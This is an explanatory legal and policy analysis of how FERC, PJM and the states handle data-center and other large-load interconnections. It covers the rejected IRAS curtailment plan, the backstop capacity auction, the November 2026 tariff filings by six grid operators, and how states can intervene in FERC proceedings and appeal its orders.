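PJM's independent market monitor thought PJM should be able to make a new load wait. In a complaint filed with FERC on November 25, 2025, the monitor asked for the tariff to make explicit that PJM may add only loads it can serve reliably, with enough transmission and generation. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that opponents said this would intrude on state authority. PJM saw the complaint as an attempt to narrow the options it was then discussing with its members.

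FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 without deciding whether PJM could have such a power. It found that the monitor had not met the basic requirements for a section 206 complaint, and said its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" (quoted in NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint*, 2026).

In January 2026, PJM's Board chose to connect data centers first and manage the shortage afterward. PJM's *Results of the CIFP Process* (2026) offered a faster connection to generators that large customers brought with them. Customers that brought none would face curtailment before PJM called on its emergency demand response. The Board also wanted PJM itself to buy new generating capacity as a backstop.

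### PJM's plan for data centers without new supply

PJM knew the curtailment plan was legally risky. It had considered ordering cuts by type of retail customer, then moved toward giving states information and letting them act, according to Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*. Richard Glick, a former FERC chairman, told the outlet that treating one class of customers differently also raised a question under the Federal Power Act's ban on undue discrimination.

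PJM filed its plan on August 13, 2026, in docket ER26-3515. It had two connected parts. Under the Bring Your Own New Capacity rules, a new large load could secure new supply to cover its own needs. Interim Resource Adequacy Service, or IRAS, would apply to any demand left uncovered. In outline, the plan worked as follows:

1. PJM would keep a registry of large loads, defined as those of 50 MW or more.
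2. For each eligible new load, it would compare the capacity the load needed with the new capacity it had brought. Only the uncovered part would fall under IRAS.
3. PJM would calculate the maximum amount of IRAS available each year, for the whole region and for each utility's area.
4. From June 1, 2027, if supply ran dangerously low, PJM would tell utilities to reduce that demand or move it to another source, such as backup generators, before cutting off other consumers.
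5. Beginning with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would stop buying capacity for load under IRAS.

PJM (2026) explained in the filing that the plan did not cover areas where a utility supplies its own capacity outside the auction. A new data center in such an area would depend on that utility's arrangements.

Under the plan, the developer of the 300 MW project could have brought 200 MW of new capacity and left 100 MW under IRAS. (This again ignores reserves and the discount PJM applies for the hours when a plant may be unavailable.) On a very hot evening, PJM could have told the utility to cut the project's demand by 100 MW while an older data center nearby kept running at full power. The next year, the developer could have avoided the cuts by bringing another 100 MW of new capacity.

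This was sensible in principle, because new plants take years to build, and a customer that needs extra supply only on a few very hot or cold days could connect much sooner if it agreed to use its own generators on those days. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented the service as a way to connect large customers while protecting households and existing businesses from outages. According to Power Magazine, PJM also stressed that it would use IRAS only when actual grid conditions required it.

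The weak point was developers' consent to IRAS. A developer could avoid it by finding new capacity, but there was very little to buy. If it found none, the federal tariff would place it among the first customers to be curtailed, whatever the terms of its retail contract.

### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

On October 9, FERC accepted the 50 MW definition and the registry but rejected IRAS and the Bring Your Own New Capacity rules. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC rejected them because parts of the plan appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that other parts were just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner concurred in a separate statement.

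On jurisdiction, FERC wrote that several provisions seemed to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. In another passage that Gayed quotes, FERC objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". With this order, FERC answered much of the question it had left open in June about disconnecting large loads when generation is scarce.

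Sending an order through a utility does not seem to be enough if PJM has already selected the retail customer to cut. PJM could reply that its instructions would have gone to utilities, as APPA described the emergency procedure, but the tariff would still have identified the customers and left the utilities no real choice.

When FERC defended demand response in the Supreme Court in 2016, it helped that participation was voluntary and that states could keep their customers out. IRAS would also have applied to data centers that had not volunteered, and states would have had no comparable opt-out.

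However, FERC said only that provisions of PJM's plan "appear" to place obligations on retail customers. Because PJM had filed the plan under section 205, FERC could reject it for lack of support without deciding exactly where its own authority ends. The order is strong evidence of how FERC would treat a similar tariff, but weaker support for the broader claim that no federal rule may ever affect one retail customer's supply more than another's.

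The discrimination problem would remain even if every customer bought at wholesale. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the curtailment plan might be discriminatory. Two data centers that each draw 300 MW during the same peak hour need the same amount of generation, but PJM would have curtailed only the newer one. A new suburb drawing 300 MW would also have added to the shortage, but IRAS would not have applied to it because no single house draws close to 50 MW.

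PJM could respond that the statute, which forbids only undue discrimination, allows it to treat new data centers differently because they differ from existing customers in ways that may matter. They account for most of the expected growth, and their developers can install backup generators before they open. PJM would have to show that these differences justify the particular cuts it proposes. If its reason is that new data centers can reduce their demand cheaply, for example, it is hard to see why an older data center with the same generators should be exempt.

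Without IRAS, a new data center in PJM remains part of the demand for which PJM tries to buy capacity, but this doesn't add any capacity. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary, concludes that FERC's decision left the issue largely to the states. PJM may file a new version of IRAS, and in November it proposed a different reform, under which it would study new loads and new generators together (Howland).

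### Designing a limit that FERC can accept

FERC has been willing to approve limits on how much power a data center takes, but it has objected to a grid operator choosing which retail customers will get less power during a shortage. Comparing the three kinds of limit shows the difference most clearly.

| Limit | Does the customer choose it? | What triggers it | FERC's position |
|---|---|---|---|
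| Interim or contract demand service | Yes, through its Eligible Customer | Demand reaches the agreed level, or the grid cannot deliver nonfirm power | Required in PJM for co-located load, and suggested for other large loads |
| Emergency disconnection | No, it is a condition of transmission service | A threat to reliability, such as damage to equipment | Suggested in June, with the terms still open |
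| IRAS | Only by bringing new capacity | A shortage of generation | Rejected in October |

The first question in drafting a replacement for IRAS is whom the tariff would bind. PJM can tell a utility to reduce the total power it takes from the grid, because the utility buys at wholesale. The utility can then decide which customers to cut, under rules that the state commission approves. A state that wants data centers cut first can require that in their retail contracts.

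For the 300 MW project, the result on a hot evening might be the same as under IRAS. PJM asks the utility for a 100 MW reduction, and the utility calls the data center, whose retail contract allows cuts of up to 100 MW in return for a lower bill. The legal difference is that the developer agreed to the limit under a state tariff, and PJM never decided which customer would lose power.

This version works less evenly than PJM's. A state might decline to have data centers cut off first, and its utility could then cut off neighborhoods while a data center stays on. Any state commission would find that choice unattractive, but the decision would belong to the state. PJM would mainly need to keep the cuts within the territory of the utility that lacked capacity, so that customers in a neighboring state did not suffer for the shortage.

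It is less clear whether PJM could assign larger cuts to utilities that have added data centers without new supply. Such a rule would bind the utilities as wholesale buyers and let them choose which customers to cut, which would address FERC's main jurisdictional objection. But a rule that counted only data centers could bring back the discrimination problem. Measuring each utility's total capacity shortfall, whatever its cause, would be safer. FERC has not ruled on such a plan.

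The other workable approach is to make the limit voluntary, as it is in the nonfirm services, but data centers must have a real choice. If PJM offered new data centers only nonfirm service, the result would look a lot like IRAS.

If the tariff also allows compulsory disconnection in an emergency, it should define the emergency narrowly. The definition should include a voltage problem that could destroy a transformer within seconds, but not a forecast of low reserves several days away, because the utility would have time to decide whose demand to reduce.

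#### Federal powers outside the tariff

FERC and the Energy Department have other powers that can apply directly to data centers. On October 21, 2026, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of company for the owners and operators of large computing loads. Troutman Energy Report says NERC was responding to concerns about how these loads behave electrically and to a FERC order of July 16. Companies in these categories could themselves have to follow federal reliability standards.

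These standards can require a data center to stay connected during a brief dip in voltage, but they will not solve the shortage. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which authorizes them, does not allow FERC or NERC to order new generating capacity, including from data center developers, or to enforce standards for the adequacy of electric service.

The Energy Secretary also has emergency powers under section 202(c). During an unexpected heat wave, the Energy Department granted PJM's request to curtail data centers and other large customers, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. PJM wanted to direct data centers with backup generators to switch to them. A temporary emergency order is a poor substitute for a tariff because nobody can plan a data center around it, but it shows that the October decision leaves some federal cuts to a retail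 customer's supply possible.

### The backstop purchase and who pays for it

PJM also responded to the shortage with a backstop plan to buy more generation. PJM would hold a one-time auction for new capacity and offer longer contracts than usual. Its first target, 6,800 MW, almost exactly matched the shortfall in the July auction.

FERC treated this plan more favorably. On September 29, it accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, until February 28, 2027. During the suspension, it is taking written arguments on how to divide the cost, when transmission owners may leave the arrangement, and how much collateral the companies that supply retail customers must post. Gayed reports that FERC found the core design just and reasonable, including an average price cap of $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and the 630 MW that analysts later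 thought possible about $128 million.

FERC understandably found this plan easier to accept than IRAS. PJM would buy capacity at wholesale, which is clearly a federal matter, and would not tell any retail customer when to stop using power. A state could still refuse to let a winning company build its plant there.

PJM had hoped to take offers from September 30 to October 21 but delayed the auction after FERC's decision (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). FERC invited PJM to file an improved version under section 205 instead of finishing the written arguments.

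As with transmission costs, FERC reviews how PJM divides the cost among wholesale buyers, and state commissions divide each utility's share among its retail customers. PJM said the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

States need to know which projects created the need for new generation. In a rare filing at FERC in October, the Energy Department argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the cost of new generation can be charged to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would be especially useful if PJM signs a long contract for a plant and the data center whose forecast demand justified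 it never opens.

### Supply that states and companies arrange themselves

A state that wants data centers to bring their own supply doesn't have to wait for PJM. NIPSCO, an Indiana utility that both generates and delivers power, set up an affiliate to help it serve large loads without putting the cost on its existing customers. FERC authorized the affiliate's power sales to NIPSCO on November 19, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC reviews these sales because they are wholesale, and because a utility might otherwise overpay its affiliate and pass the cost to customers who cannot switch utilities. Indiana still regulates the retail service.

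Companies can also secure new supply through private deals. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation for 890 MW of additional output from existing nuclear plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Gayed sees the deal as evidence that contracts can produce capacity that PJM's capped auction does not, since Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades. The deal adds supply without a mandate, but it won't fix a shortage in 2028, because only the first upgrade should be ready by then. The full amount is expected by the end of 2032.

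In a state without utility-owned generation, the commission could make a similar arrangement a condition of firm retail service. The 300 MW project might have to show a contract for 300 MW of new capacity or accept interruptions until it has one. This resembles the choice PJM wanted to offer, but it looks much less open to legal challenge when a state imposes it, because the state would be setting the terms on which its own utility serves a retail customer.

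The state would still have to stay within its own authority. It should not guarantee the new plant a price on the condition that the plant sells its capacity in PJM's auction, because the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program with that condition in 2016. It should also judge the developer's contract by whether the plant is new and able to deliver, and leave PJM to decide how much the plant earns in the wholesale market. PJM's registry, which the October order left in place, could help the state check which loads are coming, though APPA notes that PJM had also planned to collect data to help states judge whether a new load had brought its own supply.

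## How operators, states and utilities have responded, and how the orders can be challenged

All six grid operators responded to FERC's June orders in November 2026 by proposing new tariff terms rather than only defending their existing ones. FERC's first rulings should come around mid-January 2027, when the usual 60-day period ends. Few parties appear to contest FERC's authority over transmission studies for large loads. Most of the argument since June has been about who pays, how long a study should take, and whether an operator or its transmission owners may write the new terms. A state that objects to FERC's authority will probably have to wait for a final ruling before going to court, but it needs to join the relevant FERC case well before then.

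### The August pause

On July 28, PJM and most of its transmission owners filed separate requests for a 90-day pause. Silver Run Electric, another PJM transmission owner, filed its own on August 3. Constellation, the Corporate Energy Buyers Association and a coalition of PJM's industrial customers supported the July 28 requests.

FERC (2026) granted all three requests on August 14. It moved the deadline for responses in the PJM case to November 16 and for other parties' answers to December 16. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, gives a deadline of November 16 for four other operators and November 20 for SPP.

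FERC said that PJM or a transmission owner would not have to respond to the show cause order if it made a section 205 filing on the June findings by November 16. The case would then stay on hold until FERC gave further direction. A state commission waiting for December 16 may therefore find little to answer in the original docket, EL26-67. PJM's main proposal is in a new docket, ER27-531. Under FERC's usual rule, comments there are due 21 days after the filing, which would be December 7 unless FERC set another date.

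FERC also invited PJM and the owners to explain which proposals would resolve which June findings, if they wanted FERC to close the show cause case. If FERC accepts the proposals and closes the case, it will never have to decide whether PJM's old tariff was unlawful.

### What the operators filed

All the November proposals are section 205 filings. Most of the terms in the table come from Gayed's newsletter, which draws partly on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, so anyone relying on a particular term should check it in the filing. The last column reflects the June orders, under which states keep control of retail terms.

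| Operator | Date and docket | Some of the proposed terms | What the state or local utility still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO New England | Nov. 13, ER27-484 | A new application and study process; cuts to nonfirm loads when the price passes $250 per MWh | Retail terms, including who ultimately pays the study fees |
| NYISO | Nov. 16, ER27-517 | Cuts to nonfirm loads at $200 per MWh | Whether retail contracts allow such cuts, and at what discount |
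| MISO | Nov. 16, ER27-526 | A $250,000 nonrefundable fee; customers pay for upgrades even if the site is never built; cuts to nonfirm loads at $100 per MWh | How a utility recovers these costs from the developer |
| PJM | Nov. 16, ER27-531 and ER27-522 | A one-year joint study; services for flexible loads; rules for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances | Matching duties in the retail contract |
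| CAISO | Nov. 16, ER27-532 | Tariff changes for a market without the traditional federal transmission services | Retail terms and siting |
| SPP | Nov. 18–19, ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578 | A cap on the upgrade costs that the region shares; cuts to nonfirm loads at $25 per MWh | How a utility recovers costs above the cap |

SPP's cap has the most direct effect on what customers in one state pay for a data center in another. The region would share at most $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, so the limit is $25 million for any load of 50 MW or more. If the hypothetical 300 MW project and its $120 million of upgrades were in SPP, at least $95 million would have to come from outside that regional share. The cap would reduce Kansas customers' risk of paying for other utilities' failed projects, but the region could still face a large total bill if there were many capped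 projects.

In New England, the operator filed a large-load proposal jointly with the New England Power Pool, which represents market participants, and a committee of transmission owners. According to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026), the new process would begin on June 1, 2027, with a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit. It would cover loads of 50 MW or more connected above 60 kV, slightly below the 69 kV FERC suggested to PJM.

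Four operators would cut power to nonfirm loads when the wholesale price reaches a set level. This looks legally safer than the PJM plan that FERC rejected on October 9, because nonfirm customers have agreed in advance to limited service. The price level still matters a great deal to state regulators, who would have to approve retail contracts with matching interruptions. Wholesale prices commonly exceed SPP's level of $25 per MWh, so a nonfirm data center there could face frequent cuts.

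### PJM's one-year review

PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a one-year review, as Howland reported in November. Gayed says this would take about half as long as PJM's current process. A joint study makes engineering sense because a new power plant near a new data center can make some upgrades unnecessary. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reported in July that MISO also intended to study new large loads at the same time as their associated generation.

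But in June, FERC suggested that a transmission study for a large load should take no more than 60 to 90 days. PJM will have to explain why a year is reasonable, especially for a project that, like the 300 MW one, brings no power plant. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues that the plan would slow both new generation and customer connections. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which had supported the August pause.

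FERC has a fairly strong legal basis for a joint study because it already claims authority over both kinds of study. The plan could still conflict with state timetables. If the state commission required the 300 MW project's utility to answer applications within six months, the utility could answer the retail application on time but could not promise firm transmission until PJM finished its review. If the state also required that promise within six months, its deadline would conflict with the federal study period, and the federal period would probably prevail.

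Transmission owners may object for a different reason, since FERC said it would not change their role in load studies. If the joint review takes over part of those studies, PJM will need to show that its agreements with the owners allow this.

PJM also proposed to open the three new services for co-located loads to other flexible large loads. According to Gayed, customers on these services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. The June order on co-located loads has similar penalties. According to Stanisz (2026), in *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders*, FERC let PJM end service after two failures to follow a curtailment instruction and suspend it for up to 120 days after a first failure of the control equipment.

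Like the ramp limits, the suspension would apply to the 300 MW project's utility even if the developer caused the failure. The utility will therefore probably ask the state commission for a retail clause with the same five-minute limit.

### Objections to policy and objections to power

Ratepayer advocates from five states told FERC on July 17 that its PJM order failed to address how the cost of network upgrades is divided (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Their objection is to policy, and it assumes FERC has authority over transmission costs, since they wanted FERC to do more about them.

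Their complaint has some merit, because FERC left existing regional methods of dividing costs in place. PJM seems to have read the order more broadly. Bielak (2026) writes in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*, an August PJM presentation, that the order requires large-load customers to pay for the new transmission they need for firm service.

Other parties asked FERC to clarify or reconsider the June order. When PJM requested its pause, it promised to consider the concerns in those requests as it worked on cost shifting and transparency. This suggests that costs were a major part of the dispute. PJM did not challenge FERC's authority. Stanisz, a lawyer for PJM, told its members in July that FERC had relied on its transmission authority "while respecting roles/authorities reserved to the states".

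States have reacted much more calmly to FERC's June orders than to the Energy Department's proposal, probably because FERC left the physical connection alone. Their relative calm doesn't show that they consent, since a state commission that regards remote disconnection as a retail matter loses little by waiting to see the actual clause. Comments on the November filings were only beginning to come due in early December, and they will be a better test of state opinion than the summer's reaction.

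### Who may propose the new terms

PJM's transmission owners have a separate complaint, about their own authority rather than the states'. An agreement between PJM and the owners splits the right to make section 205 filings. The owners told FERC that they hold "exclusive and unilateral rights" over regional rates and rate design, including some provisions on dividing costs.

On that basis, the owners said they expected to file the standard cost recovery agreements, the rates for the new services, and any financial penalties for customers that exceed their contracted limits. They were still considering whether FERC's request for more public data would require changes to their local planning rules. PJM had already allowed for the owners' position, saying in *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach* (Bielak, 2026) that the method for charging large loads should be consistent with the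 owners' own ways of recovering costs.

The owners have strong precedent in Atlantic City Electric v. FERC, a 2002 case in which the D.C. Circuit held that FERC could not force PJM's utilities to give up their right to propose rate changes. Utilities may give up that right voluntarily, as they partly did in PJM. If PJM filed a cost recovery agreement without the owners' consent, FERC might have to reject it even if the terms were fair.

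The June order was consistent with this precedent, since FERC addressed the owners wherever a subject fell within their filing rights. Those rights let the owners propose terms first and under the more favorable standard of review, but FERC can still set replacement terms under section 206, regardless of who had the right to propose them.

States may have to follow several dockets to find all the terms. A commission that follows only PJM's main filing could read everything about studies but miss the owners' terms on minimum payments. New England's joint filing avoids most of this problem.

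#### Could states have filing rights?

Some people want states to share these filing rights in PJM. In *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205*, former FERC chairman Kelliher (2026) urged FERC to reject such a proposal. The text of section 205 supports him because it refers to filings by public utilities. In *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance*, Peskoe (2026) of Harvard Law School takes a broader view, arguing that FERC's authority over transmission governance allows it to change who holds filing rights in PJM.

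If the utilities do not agree to the change, the 2002 decision is an obstacle to Peskoe's argument. A voluntary arrangement would be much easier to defend. In SPP, a committee of state regulators can already develop a method for sharing regional transmission costs, which SPP then files. The utility formally makes the proposal, as section 205 requires, but the states have real influence over its contents.

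### From intervention to a court of appeals

Section 313 of the Federal Power Act governs challenges to FERC orders. A challenger must be a party to the case and must ask FERC to reconsider before going to court. The table applies the time limits to a hypothetical ruling in which FERC accepts PJM's main filing on January 15, 2027.

| Step | Time limit | Last day in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene and comment | Usually 21 days after the filing | December 7, 2026 |
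| Request rehearing | 30 days after FERC's order | February 16, 2027 |
| FERC answers, or its silence counts as a denial | 30 days after the request | March 18, 2027 |
| Petition a court of appeals | 60 days after the answer or denial | May 17, 2027 |

The deadline to request rehearing is February 16 because the thirtieth day is a Sunday and the next day is a federal holiday. A careful lawyer would file the week before.

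A state utility commission can intervene in a FERC case, which makes it a party, by filing a notice on time. A governor, attorney general, consumer advocate or developer has to file a motion explaining its interest in the case. In the original PJM docket, FERC told everyone who wanted to take part to intervene by July 9, even if they had already commented on the Energy Department's proposal. Anyone who files late, including a state commission, has to show good cause, and FERC is especially reluctant to admit latecomers after it has ruled.

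The comment period is the time to put evidence in the record. A state that objects to a disconnection clause should file the state law or commission order that the clause would override, with an example of how they conflict. The state should also say whether it wants FERC to reject the clause or would accept a change that PJM agreed to make.

**Requesting rehearing.** A challenger must file the request within 30 days of the order and state each objection specifically. Congress set that deadline, so FERC cannot extend it. FERC used to keep cases open for months by issuing brief orders that gave it more time to consider the requests. The D.C. Circuit ended that practice in 2020, in a gas pipeline case under a statute with nearly identical language, so a challenger can now go to court if FERC has not acted on the request within 30 days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless FERC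 or the court suspends it.

A challenger can take an order to the D.C. Circuit or to the circuit where the utility concerned is located or has its principal place of business. PJM is headquartered in Pennsylvania, in the Third Circuit. An Ohio transmission owner could go to the Sixth Circuit, where Dayton Power & Light took an earlier dispute with FERC. The court must accept FERC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, which is another reason a challenge to FERC's authority is more promising than an argument that engineers need 120 days for a study instead of 90.

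### Which order to appeal

For the most part, the June show cause order is hard to challenge in court, because courts review final decisions and FERC has found only that PJM's tariff "appears" unlawful. In 1980, the Supreme Court refused to review a Federal Trade Commission complaint that said only that the agency had reason to believe Standard Oil of California had broken the law. The company's burden of defending itself did not make the complaint a final decision. PJM is in a similar position, and states are less directly affected because the order does not require them to do anything.

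FERC's findings on its authority over the study and on the filing of payment guarantees are less tentative. A court would probably consider a challenge to the study finding premature until FERC approves or imposes study terms. The finding on payment guarantees has a more immediate effect because a utility may already have a contract with such a guarantee. A state that requires these contracts could have argued in July that the finding was ready for court review.

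The deadline for that argument was July 20, the last day to request rehearing of the June order. A state that missed that deadline can still object if FERC later applies the finding to a particular contract. FERC might reply that the objection comes too late, but the state could reasonably answer that the finding did not affect its program until FERC applied it.

A state has several better targets:

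- An order accepting a section 205 filing is normally final, and the state would attack the new terms.
- An order under section 206 that finds the tariff unlawful and sets a replacement is also final, at least for the terms it settles. The state could challenge the finding as well as the replacement.
- If FERC accepts a filing but sends some terms to further hearings, those terms usually remain too unsettled for review. FERC did this in September with parts of PJM's backstop plan.
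- After a final order, a utility often has to file revised tariff language. FERC's ruling on that language is open to challenge only for what it newly decides.

PJM's agreement to a term would not prevent a state from challenging that term. In the June order, FERC called itself a "creature of statute", with only the authority Congress has given it. If a disconnection clause regulates retail service, FERC lacks the power to approve it, even if PJM proposes it voluntarily.

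In the separate case on co-located loads, nobody could usefully appeal FERC's preliminary finding of February 2025. Parties requested rehearing of the order that FERC issued that December, and FERC largely upheld it on June 18, 2026 (Blank Rome, 2026). They then had 60 days, until August 17, to challenge those findings in court. FERC also decided new questions on June 18, including some of the rates and penalties for the new services, and a party that objected to those decisions had to request another rehearing before going to court.

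#### Pending cases

It is unclear whether anyone petitioned a court over the co-location orders by August 17. No court appears to have ruled on them, and a decision by December would have been unusually fast. Readers can check both points in FERC's docket EL25-49 and the dockets of the D.C. Circuit and the circuits that cover the PJM region.

A court could dismiss even a timely petition for review of the June show cause order as premature, without ruling on FERC's authority, because the order may not be final. If FERC did not answer the July requests for rehearing within 30 days, the time to petition ran out in mid-October.

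### What a state must show

Section 313 allows a party "aggrieved" by an order to seek review, and the Constitution requires a concrete injury that the order caused and a court could fix. Disagreement with FERC's reasoning is not enough. For example, a state that welcomed FERC's rejection of PJM's curtailment plan in October could not appeal just to get a stronger statement about state authority.

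A state's injury is clearest when a FERC order interferes with the state's own law. Suppose state law lets the state commission decide the order in which utilities cut off customers, and FERC approves a clause that lets PJM disconnect the 300 MW project first during a generation shortage. The state has lost a power it was using, and a court could restore it by setting the clause aside. The state's case is weaker if it has no such law and only might adopt one later.

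Higher bills can also be an injury, but the state has to connect them to the order. New Jersey might show that a new rule assigns its utilities a share of the cost of a line built for Virginia data centers, and that they wouldn't owe that share without the rule. A state can make this argument for itself as a buyer of electricity, and may also be able to make it for its residents. In 1985, the D.C. Circuit let Maryland's consumer advocate challenge a FERC gas order on behalf of the state's citizens, partly because Congress had expressly given states a right to seek review. Section 313 also names states and state commissions.

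### Mistakes that can lose a good argument

The most damaging mistake a challenger can make is to raise an argument for the first time in court. Section 313 bars the court from considering an objection that the challenger left out of its rehearing request, unless the challenger had a reasonable ground for omitting it. It makes no exception for objections to FERC's authority. If a state's rehearing request argues only that a study deadline is unreasonable, and the state then argues in court that FERC had no power over the study, the court will probably reject the new argument without ruling on its merits.

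The D.C. Circuit expects each challenger to have raised its own objections, so a state cannot count on one that only NARUC raised. FERC also tends to dismiss rehearing requests that refer to earlier comments without repeating the argument. A state commission that commented on the Energy Department's proposal in 2025 should repeat its arguments in full when it seeks rehearing of the 2027 order.

To be a party in all three dockets, a state has to intervene separately in EL26-67, in PJM's ER27-531 filing, and in ER27-522, which covers the ride-through rules. Filing a protest without a request to intervene does not make anyone a party. A request for clarification does not extend the deadline for seeking rehearing, so a state that is unsure what an order means should request both at once.

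### What a state can do without litigating

States can still do a good deal through their own tariffs. Linklaters points out that state rules on large loads may affect the process and cost of a connection, whatever happens to the federal proposals. Before FERC rules, a commission in the PJM region could require the developer of the 300 MW project to accept any five-minute curtailment duty that comes with its transmission service and to cover the utility's federal fees, deposits and penalties. These retail terms would protect other customers from any gap between the two contracts.

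In June, FERC mentioned a White House pledge in which data center developers promised to protect households from higher electricity prices. Customers would find such a pledge hard to enforce, but a state commission can make the same promise binding by requiring a minimum bill backed by a letter of credit.

States can also take up FERC's invitation to say which data they need about upgrades for large loads. Beveridge & Diamond expects this information to affect state cases on retail rates and large-load tariffs (*FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*, 2026). A state might usefully ask PJM to list each upgrade's cost, the share each zone pays, and whether the large load has signed a binding contract. The state's staff could then trace a charge on a utility's bill to a particular group of projects.

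States can also present their views through the Federal and State Current Issues Collaborative, a forum for FERC and state regulators. In the June order, FERC relied on the forum's February 2026 meeting, quoting commissioners from Virginia, New Hampshire, Iowa and Arizona on the need to identify costs caused by large loads. The ex parte rules make such public statements more valuable.

Some projects may leave the federal transmission system entirely. According to Stanisz, FERC clarified in June that a power plant's owner who does not want to name an Eligible Customer can take steps to disconnect the plant from PJM and serve a data center as an island. The state would then be the main authority on whether the owner may sell to the data center and what backup it needs. A state can restrict this option through its retail sales and siting laws without asking FERC.

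States outside the six regions have other ways to seek changes. In the Pacific Northwest, the main transmission operator is the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that is reforming its own rules for upgrades and connections. Beveridge & Diamond expects Bonneville may borrow from the grid operators' proposals, so Washington or Oregon could press for changes at Bonneville first. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) advises utilities in these regions to watch which approaches FERC accepts, because FERC could still extend them through a rulemaking. State regulators have the same reason to comment on cases that do not yet bind their utilities.
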